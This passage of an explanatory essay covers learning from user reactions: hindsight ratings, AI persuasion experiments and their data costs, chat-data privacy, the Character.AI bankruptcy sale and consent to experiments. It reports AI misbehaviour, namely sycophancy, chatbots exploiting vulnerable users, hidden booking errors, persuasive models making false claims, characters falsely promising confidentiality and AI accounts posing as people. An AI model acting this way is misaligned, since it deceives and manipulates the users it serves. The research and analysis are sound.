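The most direct remedy is to ask people what they think after they know the outcome. *RLHS* (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. People talked to the assistant, decided whether to buy something, and rated the assistant. They then learned what a buyer would normally find out only later, and rated it again. Satisfaction fell significantly for an assistant trained on immediate ratings. The team detected no fall for one trained with hindsight, and people's final ratings of it were higher.

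This is encouraging, but a purchase has a fairly clear outcome, and the hindsight came within the same session. Advice about a marriage may take years to judge, and few users will answer a survey about it by then. Delayed ratings also work best for mistakes that people eventually notice. In Anthropic's data, people who had adopted false beliefs still approved of the conversation after acting on them.

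Surveys can also reveal preferences that can't be inferred from behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they had wanted to spend and comparing this with the time they spent. In the example of the two feeds, users would say they wanted about 10 items from feed A and 5 from feed B. If they answered accurately, about 35 answers per feed would usually be enough to detect this difference, which a billion session lengths couldn't reveal. The company shouldn't simply minimise regret, though, because a feed could cause no regret just because nobody opens it.

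A platform can also learn from behaviour by changing the feed on purpose. Suggesting a break gives viewers a chance to reflect and leave, so if many leave at each break, impulse was probably keeping them there. These proposals come from a mathematical model, and Kleinberg and colleagues didn't test them on a real platform. Surveys have weaknesses too, partly because people give respectable answers when asked about their ideals.

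Expert reviewers can notice faults that nobody has thought to measure. The GPT-4o testers are the best example here, but they didn't clearly identify sycophancy, and one case can't show how often reviewers' hunches are right. Reviewers who talked to a chatbot as themselves would miss misbehavior that it shows only to vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs from the conversations used in training. To catch the failed bookings, a reviewer would also need to see the error message that was hidden from the user.

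Finally, developers can put less weight on approval. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness and safety fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, then varied the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Scores from the other reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Small drop in helpfulness, some drop in safety |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger drop in helpfulness, similar drop in safety |

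The smaller weight kept about a third of the gain and most of the helpfulness, but it didn't protect safety any better. A limit on optimisation also weakens the effect of everything the reward model has learned, good or bad. With the heavy penalty in the earlier example, the chatbot agrees with a mistaken user 60% of the time instead of 98%, but the penalty will equally limit the spread of any good habit that people prefer by the same small margin.

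## Does the need for data limit who can build persuasive systems?

Companies with many users can train systems on people's reactions far more cheaply than start-ups can, and some people find this reassuring about the risk of persuasive AI. If a system must practise on huge numbers of people before it can influence them, only companies with large audiences can build one. Its abilities will grow gradually, because each improvement requires another round of reactions. Outsiders will also have a chance to notice, since experiments on millions of people are hard to hide.

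A more worrying possibility is that only a few companies and governments will be able to gather enough data on people's reactions, so they could sway opinion with AI while their opponents could not. If every party and charity had a persuasive chatbot, they would at least be competing with each other.

Both arguments depend on the assumption that systems need a lot of practice on people to become persuasive. Two large sets of experiments suggest that this is mostly wrong for political persuasion in text.

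### Training a model to change minds

The larger set comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions. UK adults rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes, then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is how many points higher their final agreement was than that of a control group. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but this total counts some of the 42,357 individuals more than once.

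The team tried several ways to make the models more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Reward model for persuasion, with open models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining (estimated) | 1.6 |
| Reward model for persuasion, with commercial models | 0.6 |
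| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The instructions in the third row raised the effect by 27%, from 8.3 points to 10.6, compared with simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Once someone has found that these instructions work, they are free to use. According to the paper, post-training, meaning any training after pretraining, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, but on average the reward model added about 32% to the effect of the open models and 6% to that of the commercial ones.

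The team trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations from their first experiment. They cut each conversation off at successive turns, which produced roughly 400,000 partial conversations, and had the model predict from each one how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In use, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies to each message, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Chai used much the same method to keep people chatting, but its dataset was over a hundred times larger than this set of partial conversations.

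The team also trained open models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this brought no detectable gain. The conversations seem to have been more useful for choosing between replies than as examples to copy.

The reward model most helped Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop, raising its effect from about 6 points to about 9. It then matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and was less than a point behind a Llama model 50 times its size that used the same reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

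That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The small model wrote the replies, but the reward model that chose between them was a version of GPT-4o, a large commercial model that the team had trained through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI could refuse to train such a model for a customer it distrusted. An open model might choose between replies just as well, but the experiments didn't test one.

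The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is evidence against the idea that progress will be gradual and visible. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundred times as much computing power. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI wasn't trying to make the model better at political persuasion. The researchers couldn't see what had changed in its training, so feedback from ChatGPT's users may have contributed. If it did, the jump also supports the worry about large companies.

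### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive systems also made more false claims. With the instructions to use facts, the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% of claims to 62%, according to an automated fact-checker that agreed fairly well with professionals. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In conversations that combined the most persuasive settings, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, and 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

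The number of checkable claims a model made, true or false, predicted how persuasive it was, and models that made many claims got more of them wrong. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the team told a model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

A developer who trains on changes in people's attitudes therefore gets almost no information about accuracy. In the team's later experiments, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Developers who want a model to be accurate as well as persuasive also need to pay for data from fact-checkers or a reliable automated check, an expense that developers who don't care about accuracy can avoid.

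### Canvassers with 10,000 conversations behind them

In the second set of experiments, AI competed with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the full, retitled report of the study of expert persuaders mentioned earlier. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The debaters could choose their issues, do research beforehand and win £1,000 prizes. The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4, with written instructions to argue from facts.

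AI moved people's views by about 14 points in the first two experiments. The debaters moved views 6.0 points less than AI did in the first experiment, and the canvassers moved them 5.9 points less than AI did in a later one. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes, so if persuasiveness came mainly from practice on people, the canvassers should have been more persuasive than AI.

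The team then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have said at important moments. After coaching, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI. In the same experiment, the team limited some of the AI models to about 55 words per message, with a wait of about 92 seconds before each one. Without limits, the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limited models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones, and about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

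Slowing the models cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. That is strong evidence that volume matters, though it doesn't prove that the claims themselves made the models and people more persuasive. The limits also made the messages shorter and slower, and people rated the slowed models as less enjoyable and less understanding.

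The tie suggests that AI isn't better than a trained debater at choosing what to say in 55 words. Its advantage comes from knowing a great deal and typing fast, and neither requires practice on people. Practice might still improve its choice of words and so add to this advantage. The reward model is a rough indication of how much. It added only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models, though a better one might add more.

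The models' developers had already trained them on people's judgements of their answers, and the instruction to argue from facts came from the earlier experiments on tens of thousands of people. But the finding behind that instruction is now public, so others can use it without repeating the experiments.

Persuading people to act can require different methods from persuading them to agree. The same researchers had found earlier that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. So in their fourth experiment, on donations, they had Claude Opus 4.6 explain what a gift to the charity Save the Children would achieve. It competed against 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm, which had previously raised £824,297 for that charity.

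After the conversation, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. The difference is large, but giving up part of an unexpected pound is easier than setting up a monthly payment. The instructions also came from a previous study, so someone did have to test on real people what changes behaviour. A developer trying to change a different behaviour may have to test again.

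### The price of persuasion data

Neither paper gives the cost of the data behind the reward model, but there is enough information for an estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people they tried to persuade about £12 an hour. At that rate, a nine-minute conversation costs £1.80. People also answer questions before and after, so 15 minutes, or £3, is a more realistic allowance:

56,283 conversations × £3 = about £169,000

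If the recruitment company charges a third on top, the total is about £225,000, plus staff and computing. A national political campaign, a lobbying firm or almost any government could afford it.

A smaller dataset might have been nearly as good, because the team tried only one size. If the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the data, as Aouad and colleagues proposed for comparisons, then a tenth of the conversations would have given

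√(log 5,628 / log 56,283) = 89%

of the gain, for about £17,000 in pay. This is only a rough guide, since conversations and comparisons are different kinds of data.

The developer also has to test whether the system has improved. Judging by the margins of error in the 2025 experiments, people's final ratings vary with a standard deviation of about 15 points after adjusting for their starting views. By the usual rule, detecting a gain of δ points then takes about 16 × 15²/δ², or 3,600/δ², people per group:

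| Gain in points | Where a gain of this size appeared | People per group | Pay for two groups at £3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Reward model with open models | 680 | £4,100 |
| 0.8 | Reward model with commercial models, third experiment | 5,600 | £34,000 |
| 0.43 | Information about the person | 19,500 | £117,000 |

Finding the first large improvements takes relatively few people, and only the small refinements that come later require tens of thousands. Even the largest test in the table requires fewer people than a typical test for a rare harm.

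People are also less likely to notice data collection on this scale. A campaign that recruited 1,400 people through a survey website would look much like the many academic studies that do the same. The website's operators might spot a pattern, but a company could recruit its own customers and a government could use its own survey panel instead.

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the expert study, doesn't allow researchers to share most of the transcripts. The transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could use those labelled with their persuasive effect to train other models. Withholding them makes sense as a way to stop people who couldn't pay for their own, but it will do little to stop a government with £169,000 to spend.

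### When personal data help

Tailoring arguments to each person helped very little in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If it had worked much better than using general arguments, large companies would have an advantage that no survey could match, because they know a lot about each of their users. The researchers gave some models the person's starting view and reasons, and in later experiments also facts such as age, education, party and trust in AI. They put this information in the instructions, trained the chatbot on it, or trained the reward model on it. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

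Other studies have found larger benefits. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online with either a person or GPT-4. Some debaters received basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, it had 81% higher odds than a human debater of increasing its opponent's agreement. Without them, it had no statistically significant advantage over people.

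The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 81% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with a human, so it includes any general advantage of AI as well as the benefit of the personal facts. Its margin of error is also wide, from 26% to 161%. A study with a few hundred people per group can't detect an effect as small as 0.43 points, so studies of that size will tend to report either a large benefit or none. The much larger experiments can detect a small benefit, and they found one.

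Personal data may be more useful in advertising. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) matched Facebook adverts to people's personalities, which they inferred from likes. The matched adverts got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases. These are relative gains on small numbers, because few people click on any given advert. Other researchers have pointed out that Facebook's software influenced who saw each advert, so the groups may not have been comparable.

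A chatbot can ask someone what they think and respond to the answer, so it may need less information in advance than an advert, which has to appeal to them in a few words and can't adjust. This would help explain why a list of facts added so little in conversations. However, none of these experiments gave a model years of someone's private messages or tested an assistant that the person had confided in for months. Large companies have this kind of data, and the finding that a dozen facts hardly matter may not apply to it.

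### Does a bigger audience bring a lasting lead?

Even if a newcomer can buy enough data to start, a company with many users might pull further ahead every year, because better predictions attract more users, whose data improves the predictions further. The size of this advantage depends on how much the extra data helps, which economists have studied most closely in search and recommendation.

The benefit of more data can shrink quickly for recommendations. In *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2024), Peukert, Sen and Claussen compared an algorithm's choice of news articles with a human editor's in an experiment on a news website. The algorithm did better once it had enough data about a reader, but further data soon added little engagement. The editor did better with new readers and breaking news. Chai also got diminishing returns from its conversation data.

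A large audience does help search engines with less popular searches. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) found little evidence that keeping records for a shorter time made search results worse. But *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2022) found that a small search engine could match Google's quality only where it had enough data. Its results were worse overall because it did worse on less popular searches. An experiment that changed the amount of data and kept the algorithm fixed confirmed this.

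Suppose one company's search engine handles a billion searches a day and another's handles ten million. A common search that makes up one in a thousand reaches the large engine a million times a day and the small one 10,000 times, so both companies can learn which results people click on. For a search that makes up one in a hundred million, the large engine gets ten examples a day, while the small one gets one every ten days. The smaller company may never learn much about the rare search before the answer changes.

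A US court tried to deal with this advantage in the antitrust case against Google. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, he ordered the company to share parts of its search index and some data on users' searches and clicks with qualified competitors, though he didn't make it sell its Chrome browser. Google has since appealed.

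It isn't clear how much data sharing would help competitors. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues estimated that giving Google's search and click data to Microsoft's Bing would have a small effect on market shares. They found that people's habits and low expectations of Bing mattered more. Competitors may need more data to compete on rare searches, but that may not be enough to win users.

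A few thousand conversations can show what tends to convince most people, and more data adds little. More data is more useful for learning about unusual groups, just as it is more useful for rare searches than for common ones. If 2% of people respond to a particular kind of pressure, a test with 1,000 people includes only 20 of them, while a service with 100 million users has two million. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to treat vulnerable users differently when they were a small minority like this. A large audience may therefore give a company little advantage in ordinary argument but a considerable one in finding the people who are easiest to exploit.

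A remedy like the one in the Google case would be risky here. Sharing records of which messages changed people's minds would weaken the largest companies' advantage, but would also spread the material that the AI Security Institute is trying to keep out of circulation.

Sharing data would still leave large companies with other kinds of power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the best models can decide which positions those models will argue for, which gives them influence even if everyone has equal access. Companies with large audiences can also reach people more easily. In the political experiments, paid participants talked with the chatbots for a median of 14 minutes. A campaign with an excellent chatbot still has to find people willing to argue with it for that long, whereas many people already use popular assistants. But the researchers suggest that cheap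 persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

### Which uses the need for data slows

The need for data does little to slow the development of chatbots that make political arguments in text. Anyone with access to a leading model can tell it to argue from facts, and it will probably be more persuasive than a professional. Adding a reward model can make it somewhat more persuasive, at a price many organisations can afford. For this use, then, it is wrong to hope that the need for data will limit who can build persuasive systems, or to worry that only a few companies will be able to. Getting people to talk to the chatbot will probably be harder than building it.

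Learning how to produce lasting influence takes much longer. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, and AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. To detect a half-point difference between two chatbots' lasting effects, a developer would need at least 14,400 people per group who still answer months later. Paying for more participants doesn't shorten the wait, so even a rich company can improve a system's lasting influence only a few times a year.

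Repeated conversations might produce a larger or more lasting effect, but the experiments didn't test this. A company that runs an AI companion or assistant could test it over years by surveying its own users. A competitor would first have to persuade thousands of people to use its product for that long.

The need for data also protects large companies in recommendation and retention, where the remaining improvements are tiny. A fairly small company such as Chai can find the big improvements, but detecting a gain as small as YouTube's takes tens of millions of users. Few companies can make such refinements, as the hopeful argument holds, but those companies already have the largest audiences and can test on them without outsiders knowing.

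## What happens to the people whose conversations are collected?

Few of the people who supply this data volunteered for a study. They asked for a recipe or told an AI companion about a bad day, and the company kept a record. How the company can use that record depends on the service's settings, where the user lives, and sometimes who buys the company.

### From the chat window to the training data

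A chatbot company usually stores every message on its own servers so that the model can continue a conversation and people can return to old ones. Character.AI kept every exchange in conversations that could go on for months, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). A company can also use the stored messages to train models, test changes and choose adverts.

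King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some appeared to keep them indefinitely. Business customers usually get the opposite default. These were the main consumer terms of four services at the end of 2025:

| Service | Does the company train on chats? | How long does it keep them? |
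|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, unless the user switches this off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, if the user leaves the setting on | Up to 5 years with training on, otherwise until deletion plus up to 30 days |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes, for adults who leave activity storage on | 18 months by default, but up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have seen |
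| Meta AI | Yes, with no general opt-out in the US | No fixed period |

All four make exceptions for legal and safety reasons. Few people change default settings, as Meta found when it hid like counts, so the defaults determine what happens to most conversations. Even if a ChatGPT user has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation if they press the thumbs-up button.

People also read some conversations to rate answers or investigate misuse. Google warns Gemini users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It stores reviewed chats separately from the user's account, so clearing the account's history doesn't remove them. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors who rated conversations for Meta had seen users' names, phone numbers and photos.

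Companies often remove names before anyone reads or trains on a chat, but a long conversation can identify someone without their name. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name, and reporters soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia from her searches. People tell chatbots far more than they type into a search box. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says that chats that run for several months can identify people even without their names.

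Providers have different rules for minors. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, while OpenAI and Meta accept users from the age of 13. Gemini stores a teenager's activity only if the teenager turns storage on. King and colleagues judged that four of the six developers appeared to train on minors' chats. Age rules depend on the company knowing how old its users are. To find out, it must trust what users say, check documents or analyse behaviour, and the last two require collecting more data about everyone.

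### Adverts based on conversations

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking may get adverts for boots. The only way to opt out is not to talk to the AI. Meta left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at the start. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation for adverts.

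OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT that match the conversation. It promised not to sell conversations to advertisers, show adverts to users it believes are under 18, or place adverts near topics such as mental health and politics. A company can keep promises like these and still earn money from what people tell it, by matching adverts to conversations without giving advertisers the text. Advertising gives the company another reason to keep people talking.

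### What deletion can and cannot undo

When a user deletes a chat, it normally disappears from her history at once and from the company's servers within about a month, but a court can prevent this. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations that users had deleted. The order ended that autumn, but chats from between 13 May and 26 September stayed available to the news organisations suing OpenAI, according to Greenbot's *OpenAI wins fight to delete old ChatGPT conversations after copyright clash*. ChatGPT users tried to intervene, but the courts turned them away because they weren't parties to the case.

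Deleting a chat also doesn't undo its effect on a model that has already trained on it, because training spreads that effect across billions of numbers. For most chats this hardly matters to the person, since one comparison among a million has almost no effect on what a reward model learns. The danger is that a model sometimes memorises a passage word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 such passages, some containing people's contact details. The passages came from the web rather than from users' chats, but a model can memorise either.

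The only sure way to remove someone's data from a model is to train the model again without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation needed by dividing the data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining their predictions. If there are 20 parts and each person's data is in only one, removing a person's data means retraining one model in 20. But if the parts are chosen at random, 60 requests will on average affect 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, of them. The company can save up requests and retrain occasionally, but then people have to wait for their data to be removed. Models trained on only a twentieth of the data are also likely to be less accurate.

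Other methods adjust a finished model to stop it from producing the unwanted material. They take less computing but are less reliable. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities and found that the adjusted models still retained 21% of the unwanted material on average. Compressing the models, a routine step that reduces the computing resources needed to run them, raised the figure to 83%.

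A regulator can also order a company to destroy the model, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered this in 2021 for Everalbum, a photo app company that had built face-recognition models from users' pictures without proper consent. Destroying a model guarantees deletion but also discards what the model learned from everyone else, so regulators have rarely used this remedy.

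### The sale of Character.AI

A privacy setting depends on the company that offers it, and that company may go out of business. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that Character.AI's users spent an average of two hours a day talking to its characters. The company was losing $8–9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and it blamed legal expenses and the price of computing power and talent. Families had sued it over the suicides of two children and other harms. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to its technology and hired most of its staff but didn't want the users' data, so the company needed a different buyer for the app and its conversations.

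Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general, who enforce consumer law for the states and the District of Columbia, warned the court that any buyer would have to meet nine conditions. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these include having effective age checks, removing characters that pose as doctors or therapists, and not training models on chats beyond what users had agreed to.

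It was hard to establish what users had agreed to. The privacy policy allowed the company to disclose information in a sale of its assets, but a notice on its website said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points to another notice, which told users in the UK and the European Economic Area that they could opt out of training on their chats. The company had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer, according to the Justice Department filing that Smalley describes.

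Chatbot characters have falsely told testers that their conversations were confidential. A complaint by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) said that Character.AI offered no confidentiality and that its terms allowed it to use chats for a wide range of purposes, but in the federation's tests a character promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". In a report from January 2026, all five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters tested told a researcher that the conversation was confidential. The court ordered that a consumer privacy ombudsman be appointed, an independent reviewer who advises the judge on how a sale would affect customers.

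On 14 November, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as the opening bidder at $10 million. The contract required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). Character.AI stated in the contract that it had the necessary consents, but its statements on privacy would lapse once the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for afterwards. The assets also included training datasets, advertising data and the AI models, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). The contract excluded data that the company was legally required to delete before closing at a user's request.

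By 23 November, the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who asked the court to reject these terms. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats covered self-harm, eating disorders and sex, and each was linked to a profile, an IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. The coalition objected that the buyer could ignore the old privacy policy and deletion requests, and could resell the data without telling anyone. It wanted the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

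The judge, Brendan Shannon, accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on 24 November, after the company revealed that an investment firm, Octave, was behind it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Shannon had made this disclosure a condition. Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid worth just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. When Character.AI announced the result on 2 December, the sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

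In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It argued that Smirks and Pangs was buying a service to run, and that the chats would move so that people could keep their accounts, characters and histories. It also said that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data.

This argument has some merit. *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that many users wanted the service to survive and some were afraid of losing years of conversations. Deleting everything would have hurt them too. A buyer that runs the same app also differs from one that wants only the records. Smalley mentions that Google offered Spirit Airlines, another bankrupt company, $10 million for employees' data to train models on.

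But the states objected to what the buyer may do with the data, and the company's argument only covers why the buyer wants it. A firm can run the app and also train new models on old chats or use them for adverts. Only a binding limit would prevent that, and the November contract had none. Asking users to opt in would be a stronger protection, but buyers resist it. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt, its ombudsman recommended asking customers to opt in before Barnes & Noble received their data, and Barnes & Noble replied that this "would destroy the value of the transaction".

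Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession, but it depends on the ages people entered. The states had already warned in October that the company might have filed many children's data as adult data. The exclusion also applies only to accounts, not to models. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that the models incorporate what users typed, and pointed to earlier demands for disgorgement. If children's chats helped to train those models, the buyer will get whatever the models learned from them.

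The $32 million price comes to about $1.70 for each of the roughly 19 million US accounts not registered to minors, and it also covers the app, the brand, the models and accounts in other countries. By comparison, a single paid conversation with its surveys would have cost about £3 in the persuasion experiments. A bankrupt company's archive may therefore be one of the cheapest ways to get years of intimate conversation, at least for a buyer who is allowed to use it.

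### Consent to experiments

People whose chats a company stores may also be taking part in its experiments. Two well-known experiments became scandals because the researchers published the results or told people afterwards.

For one week in January 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw (*Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*, 2014). One group saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, which by the usual rule of thumb take about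 40,000 people per group to detect.

Critics objected that Facebook had tried to change people's moods without asking them. The researchers relied on users' agreement to Facebook's data policy, which didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. Two of the three researchers had ties to Cornell University, but its ethics board decided it didn't need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

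Defenders replied that Facebook's software already decided which posts people saw, and nobody knew how that affected their mood. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues argued in *Nature* that the experiment carried little risk, and that condemning it would teach companies to keep such studies secret. Their point about secrecy is good, since the public learned of the effect only because Facebook published it. The tiny average effect is less reassuring, because a few users who were already depressed may have been affected more.

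In the second case, researchers at the University of Zurich deceived users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people invite others to challenge their opinions. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, location and politics from their old posts. The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that these tailored comments changed the poster's mind 18% of the time, compared with 17% for untailored ones and about 3% for comments by human users.

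The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators complained that nobody had agreed to take part. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with old posts from the same forum, without experimenting on its members. The researchers answered that they had read every comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have spoiled the test, and that the public needed to know how persuasive AI could be. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform people as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

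The researchers' strongest defence is that they needed realism, since paid volunteers know they are in a study and may behave differently. But later experiments measured AI's persuasiveness with tens of thousands of volunteers who knew they were taking part. The Zurich results also may not be more realistic, because the team couldn't confirm who was behind the accounts that replied.

Companies constantly use the same methods in routine product tests. US rules on research with human subjects mainly cover studies that the federal government funds or conducts, though many universities apply them more widely. They generally require informed consent and an ethics board's approval, but the board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impractical otherwise. A company testing its own product normally falls outside these rules and only has to avoid unfair or deceptive practices.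 In the EU, data-protection law covers both research and product tests, but it doesn't require an ethics board's approval. The legal duties therefore depend mostly on who runs a test and why, and much less on how it might affect people.

The public's intuitions are an imperfect guide to whether an experiment is ethical. *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people often disapproved of a randomised test of two policies even though they would have accepted either policy for everyone. Yet a company that gives everybody an untested version exposes more people to it, and learns less, than one that runs a randomised test. Testing two colours for a button therefore needs no special consent. This argument doesn't justify a test when the company has reason to think that one version may harm people, or when the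 test works only because people are deceived.

A test of whether a warmer AI companion makes lonely people return more often falls in between. Kirk and colleagues ran such a test on adults who had agreed to take part. A company could also ask its own customers to volunteer, as OpenAI's plan for an optional early trial suggests. People who volunteer will differ somewhat from those who don't, so asking for consent makes the sample less representative.

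### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts collection most directly. Its purpose limitation rule requires a company to state why it collects personal data and bars it from using the data for an incompatible purpose. Its data minimisation rule limits collection to what the stated purpose requires. The company also can't keep the data longer than necessary. Answering a user's question and training the next model are different purposes, so the company needs a legal basis for using the conversation for each.

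Companies usually claim a "legitimate interest" in training on people's conversations instead of asking for consent, and users can then object. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this can be lawful if the company shows that its interest is legitimate, that it needs the data, and that people's rights don't outweigh the interest. The board also said that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. Data about health, religion or sex life has stronger protection and usually requires explicit consent, which is a serious obstacle for companion chatbots. Italy's regulator fined the company behind one of them, Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no valid legal basis for using people's data.

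Whether data counts as necessary depends partly on how much it helps. If gains grow as slowly as Aouad and colleagues suggest, a million comparisons are only modestly better than 10,000. A company could still argue that it needs the million to get the best possible model, but it would struggle to argue that the model wouldn't work without them. Regulators could ask for a curve showing how accuracy changes with the amount of data, which most developers can produce.

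The main US law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, protects only children under 13. It requires a parent's verified permission before a company collects a child's data, if the service is aimed at children or the company knows the user is under 13. Since the FTC tightened its rules in 2025, a company also needs separate permission to give a child's data to another firm for AI training, and can't keep the data indefinitely. It doesn't need that separate permission to train its own model on the chats. Many of Character.AI's users under 18 were teenagers, so the law didn't protect them.

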